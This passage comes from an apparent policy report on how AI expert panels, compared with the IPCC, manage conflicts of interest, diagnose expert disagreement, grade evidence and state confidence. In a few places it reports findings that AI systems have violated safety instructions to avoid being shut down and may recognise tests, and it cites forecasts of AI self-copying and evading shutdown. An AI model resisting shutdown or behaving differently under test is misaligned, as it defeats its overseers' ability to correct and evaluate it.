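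A public database of members' interests lets journalists find omissions, but it may put off experts who don't want strangers reading about their finances. Disclosure before each meeting lets outsiders object while the panel can still act, although a busy panel would have to repeat the exercise often. Confidential review by a committee may encourage franker answers, but outsiders have to trust the committee. Even insiders find the IPCC's process hard to follow. Urge-Vorsatz and Oliver Geden told the IPCC that it was unclear what happens after someone discloses an interest on a form.

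Disclosure also doesn't settle what the panel should do about an interest. The usual answer is recusal, where the member steps aside from a decision. Suppose a panel is drafting a paragraph on the reliability of developers' own safety tests, and one member works for a developer. That member may know more about the tests than the other members do. The panel could ask the member to explain how the tests work and then leave before the others agree on the wording. If the UN Panel did this with all four members from big American firms, 36 members would remain to agree on the wording.

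Recusal works less well for interests that many members share. Oweke notes that industry funds much of AI research, so a rule that excluded everyone with company funding might leave few computer scientists to take part. A workable rule would require recusal only for direct interests, such as when a finding concerns a product made by a member's employer, and would require public disclosure of the rest.

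### The UN Panel's rule, donors and staff

States strengthened the UN Panel's disclosure rule during the negotiations but made its scope less clear. A June 2025 draft only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts (United Nations, 2025). The next draft required disclosure, both with the nomination and on an ongoing basis after appointment, but dropped those three adjectives (United Nations, 2025). Under the rule in the Panel's FAQ, members must declare any financial, professional or personal interest that might give rise to a conflict. This covers potential conflicts, but it is less clear whether it covers perceived ones, where an outsider might reasonably suspect bias that isn't there.

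Members have also promised, as UN "experts on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise doesn't cover ties that involve no instructions. When the members were appointed, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Without published declarations of interest, outsiders can't check whether such a concern is justified.

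The Preliminary Report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund set up by the founder of eBay. The secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without them. The Umeå researchers complained in Tech Policy Press that the Panel had published no amounts, no conditions and no declarations of members' interests, though they added that this was not evidence of capture. They proposed a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for recusal. They also proposed pooling the funding so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular report.

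The researchers' own article is an example of a tie without apparent influence. Tech Policy Press published their criticism of the Omidyar donation even though it had received grants from the Omidyar Network, which its editors disclosed. One of the researchers, Virginia Dignum, had also sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

The secretariat is also a concern. Oweke writes that states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide it, and preferred a group of UN agencies that work on AI. The agencies compete for mandates and money, so each could gain from a report that made its own work look important. In the end, the head of the digital office, Amandeep Singh Gill, became the coordinator, and ITU and UNESCO also provided staff. The same three bodies reviewed the candidates.

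The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI built in one safeguard. The three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting reported to the Panel's members, rather than UN officials, on matters of content. The published note on this arrangement doesn't mention the nine rapporteurs, who came from UN agencies and departments.

### The Byline Times investigation

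In September 2026, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). According to the newspaper, the UN replied by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

The Panel's publications confirm only a little of the background. Neither company is on its donor list, and no member's biography gives either as an employer, so any ties through funders are indirect. The donor list gives no amounts or conditions, so it is a poor basis for confirming or dismissing the newspaper's account.

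Even a fully documented tie would show only that the same funder had supported both an AI company and the Panel or people connected with it. To show influence, a critic would need, for example, a passage that members softened after a donor objected, or a finding more favourable to a company than the evidence allows. The UN's acknowledgement doesn't show influence, because an organisation can accept that a conflict exists without accepting that it changed a finding. The Preliminary Report is also unflattering to the industry, stating that AI agents already violate instructions and that concentrating AI in a few firms could undermine democratic accountability. But a donor could influence a report without making it praise the industry. A donor worried about catastrophic risk, for example, might be content with a report that gave the subject more space than members with no tie to the donor would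 have chosen.

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) raises a related question about Yoshua Bengio's work for the British government. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was its "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair of the AI Safety Report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl complains that officials may manage each role properly while nobody checks how the roles combine. This is a gap in oversight, not evidence that Bengio changed a finding. A declaration listing all of a member's roles, with the committee's decision on each, would close much of this gap.

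### When experts should declare their interests

Members of the IPCC Bureau disagreed in early 2026 about whether experts should submit their conflict-of-interest forms when a government nominates them or only after selection. Seneviratne and Robert Vautard favoured the earlier date. They argued that discovering a conflict after selection is very disruptive because an author team depends on a particular mix of people. Bureau members had submitted their own forms at nomination, which Seneviratne and Urge-Vorsatz saw as a precedent. Vautard added that early forms would ease the pressure on Bureau members when a government delegate applies to be an author.

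Nory, Ladislaus Chang'a, Noureddine Yassaa and Saudi Arabia opposed requiring nominees to submit conflict-of-interest forms before selection. There are thousands of nominees, and most will never be selected. The objectors feared that the IPCC would rule out experts because of the sector they work in before considering their merits, and that the extra paperwork would burden nominees from developing countries most. Lukorito, Chang'a and Yassaa suggested that the call for nominations instead include clear guidance on what might count as a conflict.

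The IPCC chair thought that the timing of conflict-of-interest forms also affects the remedy, because early submission implies excluding the expert, whereas later submission leaves room for other solutions. But by Vautard's argument, early forms would let the IPCC write to an expert before selection, setting out how to manage a conflict, and the expert could then decide what to give up. Early submission leads to exclusion only if the selectors have no other remedy, and the Bureau agreed that they needed better guidance on remedies.

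The IPCC could meet both sides' concerns by first shortlisting candidates on merit, then asking only those on the shortlist for conflict-of-interest forms before the final selection. Fewer people would have to fill in the forms, and the IPCC would still know about conflicts before building its teams. The UN could do the same when it next recruits members for its AI panel.

### Who chooses the topics

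Membership also affects what a panel chooses to write about. The Umeå researchers objected that the Preliminary Report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. They noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members.

The structure of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report only partly supports the critics. Three of the eight findings in its main chapter on the evidence concern unequal power over AI or unequal access to it, and another concerns human rights, including children's. But on the report's web page, the "central warning" is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. The critics' complaint about the method is stronger. The members wrote that they had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities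 and risks, but did not explain how they had ranked them.

In July the panel's members named child safety and the environment among possible subjects for thematic briefs. The first two briefs were instead about the Hugging Face incident and national AI capacity. A serious incident is a good reason to change plans, but if the panel published its reason for each choice, readers could judge whether it had passed over child safety for something more urgent or because fewer members advocated for it.

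The IPCC's experience suggests that the choice of people also matters when a report is being planned. Urge-Vorsatz proposed that a steering committee from varied regions and disciplines select the participants in scoping meetings, where experts outline a report before it is drafted. The UN Panel could ask each member to rank possible topics privately, before any discussion, and then publish the results by field, because a simple average would mostly reflect the preferences of the 32 computing specialists. The breakdown would show whether the lawyers and economists the Panel consults would have chosen differently. Since the members have also offered to take on tasks set by states, they should mark which topics came from governments.

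## Finding out what the experts disagree about

Once a panel has chosen a topic, its members need to find out what they disagree about before anyone drafts text. The dispute over AI and young workers shows how this can go wrong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took the contrast between the American and Danish studies as a sign that institutions matter, but *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes the Danish study differently. It says that Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among early-career workers in Denmark, but that the decline had no strong link to whether firms had adopted generative AI.

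On that reading, employment fell in both countries, and the researchers disagree about whether AI was the cause. The difference matters to a labour minister. If Danish institutions protected young workers, other countries might copy them. If something else is reducing entry-level hiring in both countries, copying Denmark would achieve little.

### Six kinds of disagreement

Experts can disagree about definitions, data, methods, causal models, forecasts or values, and each kind of disagreement has its own remedy. A causal model is an account of what produces an effect, such as the idea that AI raises output by making existing tasks cheaper.

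| Kind | Question that detects it | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | If we both used your definition, would we still disagree? | Agreeing on a term, or giving results under each definition |
| Data | Are we relying on the same observations, and do we both trust them? | Sharing, checking or collecting data |
| Methods | Given the same data, would we analyse them differently or ask for different proof? | Running both analyses, or agreeing on a test in advance |
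| Causal models | If we agreed on every measurement, would we still disagree about what produced it? | A study for which the rival models predict different results |
| Forecasts | Do we agree about the present but expect different futures? | Time; until then, ranges and early indicators |
| Values | If we agreed on all the consequences, would we still prefer different actions? | No study; governments have to make the choice |

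Each side can start by writing the disputed claim as one sentence that includes the quantity, the place and the dates. Each then restates the other side's position until the other side accepts the restatement. Next, the members work down the table, starting with definitions, because a difference in wording can look like any other kind of dispute and is the easiest to remove. Finally, each side names a result that would change its mind. A member who can't name one may be defending a value, or may hold a belief about causes that no feasible study could test. Someone should then give the drafters a note listing every kind of dispute involved, since many disputes are of more than one kind.

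Experts' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second. Two panel members could therefore cite dates almost 70 years apart without disagreeing about the technology.

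Disagreements about values are harder to detect because people usually defend their values with facts. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* examines why reviewers disagree about whether biological research could be misused. Some know different things about the possible harms, which better background material and discussion can help resolve. Others differ in how much risk they will tolerate, and the study suggests aligning their standards. An AI panel can use the same distinction, but it can't set the standard for acceptable risk without prescribing policy.

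### Why estimates of AI's productivity gains differ

Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.71% over ten years. Karger and colleagues place his estimate at the sceptical end of the literature. They cite Filippucci, Gal and Schief, who expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth, and Aghion and Bunel, who expect it to add 0.5 to 1.3.

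The first check, for definitions, shows that the estimates cover different periods. Acemoglu's figure of 0.71 points is the total for a decade, or about 0.07 points a year, while the others are annual. A drafter who compared 0.71 with Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.5 to 1.3 would conclude that they agreed, when Aghion and Bunel's estimates are between 7 and 18 times as large as Acemoglu's. The OECD's estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year needs separate treatment because it is for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment.

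In Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the method is a version of Hulten's theorem. The gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks that AI affects, weighted by their economic value, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu built up each of these two numbers from two others:

- **Share of tasks affected:** 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. 0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%.
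- **Average cost saving:** AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks. 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.154, or 15.4%.
- **Gain in TFP:** 0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071, or 0.71%.

The 27% is the average saving from AI in two experiments, about 40% on writing tasks and 14% on customer support. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other three at Acemoglu's values. The higher values are illustrations, except for the 40% saving.

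| Input | Acemoglu's value | Higher value and ten-year gain | Gain if the input were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 40% gives 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% gives 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% gives 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 70% gives 0.9% | 1.2% |

The bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range is roughly 5% over ten years. Raising any single input to 100% would not produce that figure, but raising the first two together could, because they determine the share of tasks affected. If Acemoglu's cost saving of 15.4% is right, AI would have to affect about 32% of tasks instead of 4.6%. If his 4.6% is right, the cost saving would have to be more than 100%, which is impossible. Within this formula, then, the gap comes mainly from how many tasks AI can do and how many of those tasks firms will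 find worth automating.

Part of that dispute is about data. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and AI agents that write software may have quite different costs. The experiments behind the 27% are also old for this field. They tested chatbots that answered one request at a time, whereas by May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert about three hours. Newer measurements could narrow this part of the dispute fairly quickly, but they will help less with forecasting how many firms will automate by the end of the decade.

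The remaining dispute is about causal models. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels, above all research. If AI helps scientists find new ideas faster, productivity could keep growing faster year after year, and no values of the four inputs would capture that. Acemoglu states that his result holds only so long as AI works through savings on individual tasks, so the objection is to the estimate's scope, not its arithmetic. Aghion and Bunel also think the gains will probably be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas.

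There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up scientific discovery. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites automated chemistry laboratories in which AI agents sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. But discovering a material is an early step towards selling a product, and a gain at that step may only move the delay to the next. A study that followed such discoveries through to production would help to decide between the two models, which another estimate of the tasks exposed to AI would not.

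### What economists forecast in 2026

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected TFP to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, compared with a recent rate of 0.97%. That increase of roughly 0.2 percentage points is about three times Acemoglu's 0.07, although the economists' forecast covers everything that affects productivity, not only AI. Their median forecast for growth in gross domestic product (GDP) was 2.5% a year.

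The survey also separates two questions that people often mix up, how fast AI will improve and what a given improvement would do to the economy. Each participant gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth under each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average and expected GDP growth of 3.3% a year by 2030 if it happened.

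The team then divided up the variation in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030. About 84% of it was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast, 16% was disagreement about growth at a given level of AI capability, and only 0.3% was disagreement about how capable AI would become. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the dispute was "about the AI, not about the economics".

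The method probably understates disagreement about capability, because the team merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, and economists disagreed widely about how likely the slow one was. The middle half of their estimates ran from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, so moving from 17% to 60% would change expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A more serious problem, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that two economists may both accept the word "rapid" and still imagine AI systems with different capabilities.

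Even so, these economists' written reasons were about how slowly firms adopt new technology, shortages of energy and chips, and ageing populations. A drafting team should collect evidence on those points, because a panel of economists like these would gain little from another chapter on AI benchmarks.

### Obtaining estimates from experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical judgements and reasons from experts. Members first make their estimates separately, so that nobody drifts towards the chair's number. Each gives a best guess, a low value and a high value. The low value might be one they think the truth has only a 10% chance of falling below, and the high value one they think it has only a 10% chance of exceeding. They then exchange reasons, preferably anonymously, and revise their estimates in private. Karger and colleagues did the first part of this and let participants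 correct inconsistent answers, but the economists did not debate one another.

The last step is to report the spread of members' estimates as well as the average. Suppose five members expect AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth and five expect 1.1. A finance ministry that saw only the average, 0.6, could plan for a number that no member believes, without knowing that the panel had split into two camps with different causal models.

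Medians can hide just as much. The median economist in the 2026 survey expects GDP growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. When the researchers pooled everyone's full range of forecasts, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%.

Even a full range may be too precise where experts know very little. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might or might not have one. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. An expert who answers "a third" hides that nobody has looked at those three sides. A panel can avoid this by letting members give a lower and an upper bound and say what they would need to know to close the gap.

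### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Some experts still disagree after explaining their reasons to each other. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI estimated the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other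 group, summarised that person's views and looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their forecasts. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 cruxes.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The discussions didn't cause all of this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI.

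One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. So different expectations about the next few years explained little of the dispute.

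The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100, with both putting the chance at about 90%. They differed over how long AI would then take to become far more capable than people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

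The underlying disagreement was about methods. The concerned group gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted demonstrations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in laboratory settings AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. A panel could ask its own sceptics whether such results have changed their estimates and, if not, what kind of demonstration would.

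A panel that tries this method should not expect experts to switch sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned when its theory applied.

### The current expert panel

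The institute now runs a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys many of the same people every month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts (97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people in industry), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In LEAP's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts, far more than in the economists' forecasts of growth. The balance between doubt and disagreement evidently depends on the question, so a panel has to measure it each time.

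Asking experts the same question again shows whether their opinions are changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, though one point is a big step on this scale.

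The next survey covered the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one on this scale occurred. Historians of nuclear power or aviation could help with that question, but a panel would know to invite them only if it had recorded the experts' reasons as well as their percentages.

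### What surveys of experts can't establish

All of these results depend on who took part. The institute picked people for the adversarial collaboration because their views were far apart, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group. The gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team reweighted the answers, but this can't correct for an interest in AI that made some people willing to complete such a long survey.

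Organisers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that one question had asked participants to predict how their own panel would later judge AI progress, not what that progress would be.

A survey of experts shows what they believe, which is only indirect evidence about the world. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, so knowing the subject had given the experts no clear advantage.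 Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100.

Surveys are still useful where direct evidence is missing, provided the text distinguishes expert opinion from direct evidence. A 2026 survey in which the median economist expected growth of 2.5% shows what economists expect, but the claim that "AI will have little effect on growth" needs support from studies of the economy.

### How a wrong diagnosis appears in a draft

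The easiest mistake to spot is calling for more research to settle a dispute over values. A draft might read: "Experts and the public disagree about whether governments should guarantee jobs to people displaced by AI. More research on AI's effects on employment is needed." In the 2026 survey, the median economist expected 61% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 62%. Yet 14% of the economists supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. A better employment forecast would do little to close the gap in support.

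The two groups may still disagree about some facts, such as what a guarantee would cost or whether it would draw workers away from private firms. The drafters could ask both groups to estimate those effects. If the estimates differed, the drafters could list the studies that would help. If the estimates matched, they could drop the call for research and explain that the groups expect the same results but weigh security, public spending and the role of the state differently.

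A draft's wording can reveal other mistakes. When a draft gives a very wide range without explaining it, such as "between 2047 and 2116", the drafters have often combined answers to different questions. "Results vary by country" may conceal a dispute about causes, as in the Danish case. The sentence "estimates of AI's effect on productivity range from 0.07 to 1.3 points a year, and better data will narrow the range" is only partly right. Better data could establish how many tasks firms can profitably automate, but the drafters would also need to explain that the lowest estimate leaves out any effect of AI on research, and that economists disagree about how large that effect will be.

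## Weighing contested evidence and stating confidence

Once a panel knows what kind of dispute it faces, it has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. This is harder for AI than for most subjects because researchers often publish before peer review, developers may replace a model within months of a test, and sometimes only the company that sells a product can study it fully. A panel would have little to write about current systems if it accepted only independent, peer-reviewed studies, but accepting everything would lead it to repeat developers' advertising.

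### Which sources to admit

The UK government accepts in its procedures for the AI Safety Report that "not all sources used will be peer-reviewed". Authors must cite "only high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. But officials didn't define "high-quality", so the authors and the chair have to judge it case by case.

The IPCC (2013) has more detailed rules on which sources authors may cite. Authors give priority to peer-reviewed work, but they may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, companies and research institutions if they check the quality of each one. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications are never acceptable. Authors who cite a document that isn't publicly available must send a copy to the IPCC's technical staff. Reviewers can ask to see it, and the secretariat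 keeps it in case somebody later alleges an error.

The IPCC's rule on unavailable documents would suit an AI panel well, because a company might offer to show panel members a test result in confidence. But the IPCC's ban on blogs would be a poor fit. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report cites a blog post by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. After Mozilla began using advanced AI models to look for flaws, its security fixes rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Mozilla knows its own bug records better than any journal's reviewers could, yet the IPCC's rules would exclude its post and might admit a glossy industry report.

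An AI panel could admit unreviewed work, as the AI Safety Report does, but let reviewers see every source, as the IPCC does. It would still need to define "high-quality", and a short list of questions would do that better than a list of acceptable formats.

### A grading sheet for AI evidence

| Question | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced it? | People with no stake in the result | The company that sells the product |
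| Who can see the data? | Outsiders can get the data, the test questions and the scoring method | Only the company can |
| Has anyone repeated it? | Another team found much the same with its own data | One team reported one set of results |
| How old are the models? | People use them now | Developers have since replaced them |
| Does the test fit real use? | Ordinary users did their ordinary work | The system did short, artificial exercises |

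Authors should fill in the sheet for each claim, because the same paper can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. They shouldn't add the grades into a total, because a study could do well on four questions and still be useless if it tested the wrong thing. It is more helpful to note which weakness matters most and which way it probably biases the result.

Tests of older models usually underestimate what current AI can do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a test in which AI agents beat human researchers at AI research tasks of up to two hours but did worse at eight-hour tasks. Its members noted that AI had improved since then and called such results "a floor, not a ceiling". Old safety test results are harder to adjust, because newer models may be safer or may just be better at recognising a test.

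Whoever fills in the sheet also has to reread the source. The tenfold speed-up in materials discovery at automated chemistry laboratories comes from the summary of the Preliminary Report, but the body of the report describes a tenfold increase in "data throughput", the amount of data a laboratory collects in a given time. A laboratory can collect data ten times faster without discovering useful materials ten times faster.

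The economy chapter contains a larger slip. The Panel gave economists' median forecast for AI's contribution to productivity growth as roughly 1.2% a year. That figure, from the survey by Karger and colleagues, covers productivity growth from all causes, so the chapter makes the gain economists expect from AI look several times too large.

### Evidence from developers

The UN Panel's members warned that the companies under evaluation design most of the safety tests, and that nobody outside those companies verifies the risk thresholds they set. In Tech Policy Press, the Umeå researchers replied that the Panel's own claims about AI capabilities "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and the doubling time for the tasks that agents can complete. They argued that a panel can't call self-assessment a structural weakness and then rely on it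 without stating how it corrects for that weakness.

The Panel did leave out that explanation, but "developer-adjacent" covers several kinds of ties to developers. The members reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The research group Epoch AI built the test, but OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the questions. Readers should know about OpenAI's role, although it doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the questions. The doubling time comes from METR, which sells no AI models but needs companies' cooperation to test some of them. By contrast, only the developers can confirm the report that AI writes 75% of their new code, and they gain if investors believe it.

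A panel should consider developers' evidence, because only developers have records of how people use the most popular systems. To judge how credible that evidence is, the panel can ask what the company stood to gain by reporting it. A company that reports a fault in its own product is usually more credible than one that reports a success. This test has limits in AI, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise the model.

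Readers also need to see where a claim came from. The second full edition of the AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) has a star beside many references to companies' own documents. In its list of AI systems, the references for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3 have stars, while the reference for Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, has none. The reference for AlphaFold 3 has no star either, although Google DeepMind helped to build it, so the lack of a star doesn't prove independence. Few ministers read reference lists, so naming the source in the sentence itself, as in "according to OpenAI", would reach more of them.

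### The IPCC's calibrated language

After grading the sources, a panel has to tell readers how much to trust the finding. IPCC authors do this with calibrated language, which is a set of fixed terms for degrees of confidence or probability, each with a published definition. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current version.

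Authors begin by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement in the scientific literature as low, medium or high. A panel can't establish this agreement by counting its own members' votes.

From these two ratings the authors choose one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula. Two teams may assign different levels to the same pair of ratings, but confidence should rise as the evidence and agreement improve. The rules also limit when authors may state a level at all:

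- **Robust evidence and high agreement:** authors give a level of confidence or a probability.
- **Only one of the two:** they do the same if they can. Otherwise they print the two ratings, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement".
- **Limited evidence and low agreement:** they print only the two ratings.

Authors should report findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they included each one. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as a plain fact.

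A separate scale covers probability. Authors may use it when they have a statistical analysis, results from models or a formal survey of experts.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
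| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is both "likely" and "extremely likely". Authors should use the most informative term they can support, or a more exact figure, such as 90–95%, if they have one. They may use "about as likely as not" only when they have reason to put an outcome near 50%, not when they don't know how likely it is. The terms can still mislead readers, who interpret them differently when the possible consequences are severe.

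How much authors should state depends on how much they know. If they can't tell whether an effect is positive or negative, they explain what it depends on and assign no confidence. If they know only its direction, they give their confidence in the direction. With better evidence, they can give a rough size, then a range, then probabilities. An AI panel could use the same steps for employment. It might have some confidence that hiring of young workers has fallen in certain occupations, but be unable to assign any to a figure for total jobs in 2035.

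Mastrandrea and colleagues also required a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors got from the evidence to the rating. They warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down a judgement before discussion starts, as in expert elicitation.

The IPCC does not appear to have replaced this guidance for its seventh assessment, which is now under way. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), written for two workshops in February, still cited the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. One aim of the workshops, according to the IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025), was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen assessments of uncertainty. In a systematic review, researchers find and appraise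 studies by explicit rules. Some IPCC author teams have refused to use such reviews, arguing that people still choose the question and the studies subjectively.

In the same proposals, the IPCC's chair noted that new procedures are harder to apply once work has begun. The UN Panel has no defined confidence scale, and the Umeå researchers urged it to adopt one. The Panel would do best to choose one before drafting the 2027 report.

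### Why confidence and probability must stay separate

Suppose a health ministry is considering two medical chatbots. Researchers tested the first in 20,000 real consultations, and it gave dangerous advice in 1,000 of them. They tested the second in 20 invented conversations, and it gave dangerous advice in one. The best estimate of the error rate is 5% for both.

The ministry should trust the first estimate far more. Even if the conversations were a random sample of real use, the standard 95% interval would be about 4.7% to 5.3% for the first chatbot and about 0.1% to 25% for the second. Invented conversations may also differ from real ones in ways that no interval captures. If a panel merged probability and confidence into a single label, such as "moderate risk", the ministry couldn't tell that the second chatbot mainly needs more testing.

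Treating confidence and likelihood as the same thing is most dangerous when confidence is low. "Low confidence" that AI agents could disable a power grid means that the evidence is poor or that researchers disagree. An official who read it as "unlikely" might ignore a serious threat because few people had studied it.

The IPCC's conventions make this mistake easier because authors who give a probability can leave out their confidence if it is high or very high. The word "likely" on its own therefore implies that the evidence is good, but readers who haven't seen the guidance won't know that. An AI panel with many readers new to the subject should print both the probability and the confidence level, as in "about a 5% error rate (low confidence, because researchers used only 20 invented conversations)".

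### How the IPCC handled climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level. The IPCC's estimate of it has changed in an unusual way.

| Assessment | Best estimate | Likely range | Outer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | About 3°C | 2–4.5°C | Very unlikely below 1.5°C |
| Fifth (2013) | None | 1.5–4.5°C | Extremely unlikely below 1°C, very unlikely above 6°C |
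| Sixth (2021) | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | Very likely between 2°C and 5°C |

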